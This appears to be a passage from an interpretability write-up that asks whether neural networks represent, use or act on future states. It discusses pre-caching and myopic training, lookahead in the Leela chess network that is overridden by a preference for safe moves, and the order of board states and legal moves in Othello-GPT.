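The transformer could fetch the ten earlier numbers in its second layer and compute all the sines and their sum there, so the separate sines would never appear between layers. Or it could compute sin(10x(n)) in its first layer as soon as it reads x(n), even though the value doesn't help with the current output, and later positions could then read it.

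Networks trained in the ordinary way computed sin(10x(n)) early, and linear probes could recover it after the first layer at position n. The probes could not have computed it from x(n), because the two are almost uncorrelated. Networks trained without any incentive to compute early had an error of 1.03 when the bit was 1 in 30% of cases, compared with 0.003 for ordinary networks and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. One layer had too little capacity to compute ten sines. This supports premise 5 for complicated futures, since a network that has to spread a computation over several layers leaves intermediate results where a probe might find them.

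### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A future state may also be readable without serving any plan, and the same experiments bear on this. Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons an activation might help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something for later that may not be useful now, like the early sines. In the breadcrumbs case, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones.

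Their sine task also contains an example of breadcrumbs. The final activation at one position holds the sum of ten sines for the present output, and nine of them recur in the sum for the next position. If the bit is always 1, a linear probe on that sum alone can explain 81% of the variance in the next output and 25% of the variance five positions ahead. The probe's score would fall with distance much as it might if the network were planning, even though the network computed the sum only for the present output.

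To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues changed how the network learns. Ordinary training minimises the total loss

ℓ = ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(N),

where ℓ(j) is the error in the prediction at position j. The computation at position i affects ℓ(i), but also the later errors, because later positions read its activations. Training therefore adjusts that computation using the gradients of ℓ(i), ℓ(i+1) and so on up to ℓ(N). Their alternative, myopic training, keeps only the gradient of ℓ(i). Later positions can still read the earlier activations, but their errors no longer influence how the network computes them. The extra loss of a myopically trained model, which they call the myopia gap, shows how much preparing for later tokens is worth.

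On the sine task, ordinary networks did much better than myopic ones even when the bit was 1 only 1% of the time. A given sine then had about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed, but ordinary networks still computed it. Their error, divided by the frequency of the bit, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic networks.

For text, they trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch with both ordinary and myopic training, on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The average loss per token was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic model, and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier tokens. Access to earlier tokens therefore reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94% of that reduction from features that training had shaped only for the next token. The myopic model was better at the start of a sequence, where it could use all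 its capacity to predict the next token, and fell behind as the text grew longer.

Wu and colleagues then compared ordinary and myopic training on the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap grew with size. They conclude that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs and that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest model they tested. The absolute size of the gap is less certain. They started the Pythia runs from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training, so features for later use could have survived the myopic training and made the gap look too small. The sequences were also short, and the largest model was far smaller than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 in which Ma and Rui could redirect a rhyme from the newline.

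The amount of pre-caching also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply. On four-digit by eight-digit multiplication, the model reached 99% accuracy with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training. When they padded numbers of up to five digits with more zeros, the ordinary model improved, presumably because it used the extra positions to compute. The myopic model's accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. A small myopia gap on ordinary text therefore doesn't show that the same architecture can't prepare ahead when a task requires it.

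These results weaken the inference from a readable future token to a plan, because a probe can't distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-cached features. The myopic GPT-2 got nearly all the benefit of context from breadcrumbs, so a feature that is a by-product when the network computes it can still matter later. Pre-caching also need not produce a representation that resembles a future output. The early sine is used to compute later outputs, but a probe for a specific later output could miss it.

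### Lookahead that loses to a preference for safe moves

A network may compute and use a future state without that state determining what the network does. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of lookahead in Leela on puzzles it solves, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles it nearly solves. To find the move Leela would choose after a given layer, the study switched off all later layers except for the steps that rescale the activations, then passed the result to the layers that output a move. These shortened networks generally played better the more layers they kept. In a tournament between them, the version without the last layer had an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 1,670, and the full network had 2,268.

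On some puzzles, however, a shortened network found the winning move but the full network played a different one. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, the study collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. It also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves, given the correct moves before it, so that Leela could follow the winning line once it was started.

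The forgotten puzzles still showed all the signs of lookahead, which raised the probability of the winning move, but not enough for the network to choose it. Patching the target square of the third move had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A bilinear probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of that drop may come from the puzzles themselves. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the key weight in attention head L12H12 had more effect than removing all the head's other weights together. In one example, removing the key weight cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

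In the forgotten puzzles, Leela usually replaced a bold move with a quiet one. The winning line included a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela chose a move that neither captured nor gave check in 68.3%. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranked first after the attention step of the last layer, so the change mostly happened in the feed-forward step that follows. In 97%, Leela's separate output for the chance of winning was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it played.

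To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the study added a vector to activations near the end of the network, which made Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering of this kind raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. It was not very specific, since it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set but also 34.4% of those that no shortened network had solved. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so encouraging bold play would help with many of them whether or not it removed an override. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles fits the study's explanation, but it would also be higher if the correct moves in those puzzles were closer to being the network's top choice.

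The study also checked whether Leela's training had favoured the wrong move on the forgotten puzzles. Leela learns to match the results of a search, and when the study ran that search on these puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The training objective would therefore have favoured the solution, so the failure came from the network rather than the objective.

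Leela looked ahead in these puzzles but still missed them, so a wrong move does not show that it failed to look ahead, and decoding the third move with a probe does not show that Leela will play the line.

### Legal moves before the board

In Othello-GPT, a readable board state sometimes appears too late to explain the output. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their linear probes classified all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions, read through its output layer, were exactly the legal moves. A network that worked out legal moves from the board should represent the board in an earlier layer. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and increasingly so as the game went on.

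The strict test for the board could explain part of this. A probe that is right on 99% of squares, with independent errors, gets the whole board right only 53% of the time. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two looser tests, one requiring 90% of the squares to be right and the other requiring only the squares that make each legal move legal. The moves still came first in many late positions.

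Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. A rule might combine "empty" with "surrounded by my discs", for example. But editing the network's board representation showed that the network still uses it in the second half of the game. The network may have several circuits for the same task, or it may make an initial prediction in early layers and refine it later with the board. The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether the network stops tracking the exact board because it has other circuits, or relies on other circuits because it fails to track the board.

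The same question of order arises for future moves. Once a chess network has settled on its first move, the likely third move often follows from it, so a probe in a late layer might detect a consequence of the decision rather than a reason for it. A probe score alone would not show which came first. In Leela, patching activations on the third move's target square in the middle layers changed the first move, which is good evidence that the network represented the third move before settling on the first.

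### Represented, used and decisive

These cases involve three claims about a future state, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Represented: the activations encode it | A probe beats its baseline | The rhyme word on the newline in Qwen3-32B |
| Used: the output depends on it | Changing it changes the output as predicted | Lookahead in Leela's forgotten puzzles |
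| Decisive: the output follows it even when other computations favour something else | The network acts on it where the two conflict | The edited route in Sokoban, which the agent followed although it normally takes the short one |

Each example passes the test in its own row, but the first two fail the test in the next row. Swapping the newline's activation in Qwen3-32B hardly changed the rhyme, and Leela's lookahead affected the move probabilities but was outweighed.

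The test for use also has false positives. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for the word "for" in one programming task, Gemma-2-2B stopped writing the word and produced invalid code. This formally met both of their criteria for planning. But the word was already in the prompt, and an edit can remove a later word by damaging the model, so they labelled the case "can't say" and left it out of their counts.

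A null result from a probe bears directly only on the first claim. Proof that the network represents nothing about the future would settle all three, because a future state must exist somewhere in the network's computation to be used, and must be used to be decisive. A failed probe is much weaker evidence than that. In the maze with rewards on a sign, the probe for the second move does no better than its baseline, even though the rewards for the second move determine every first move.
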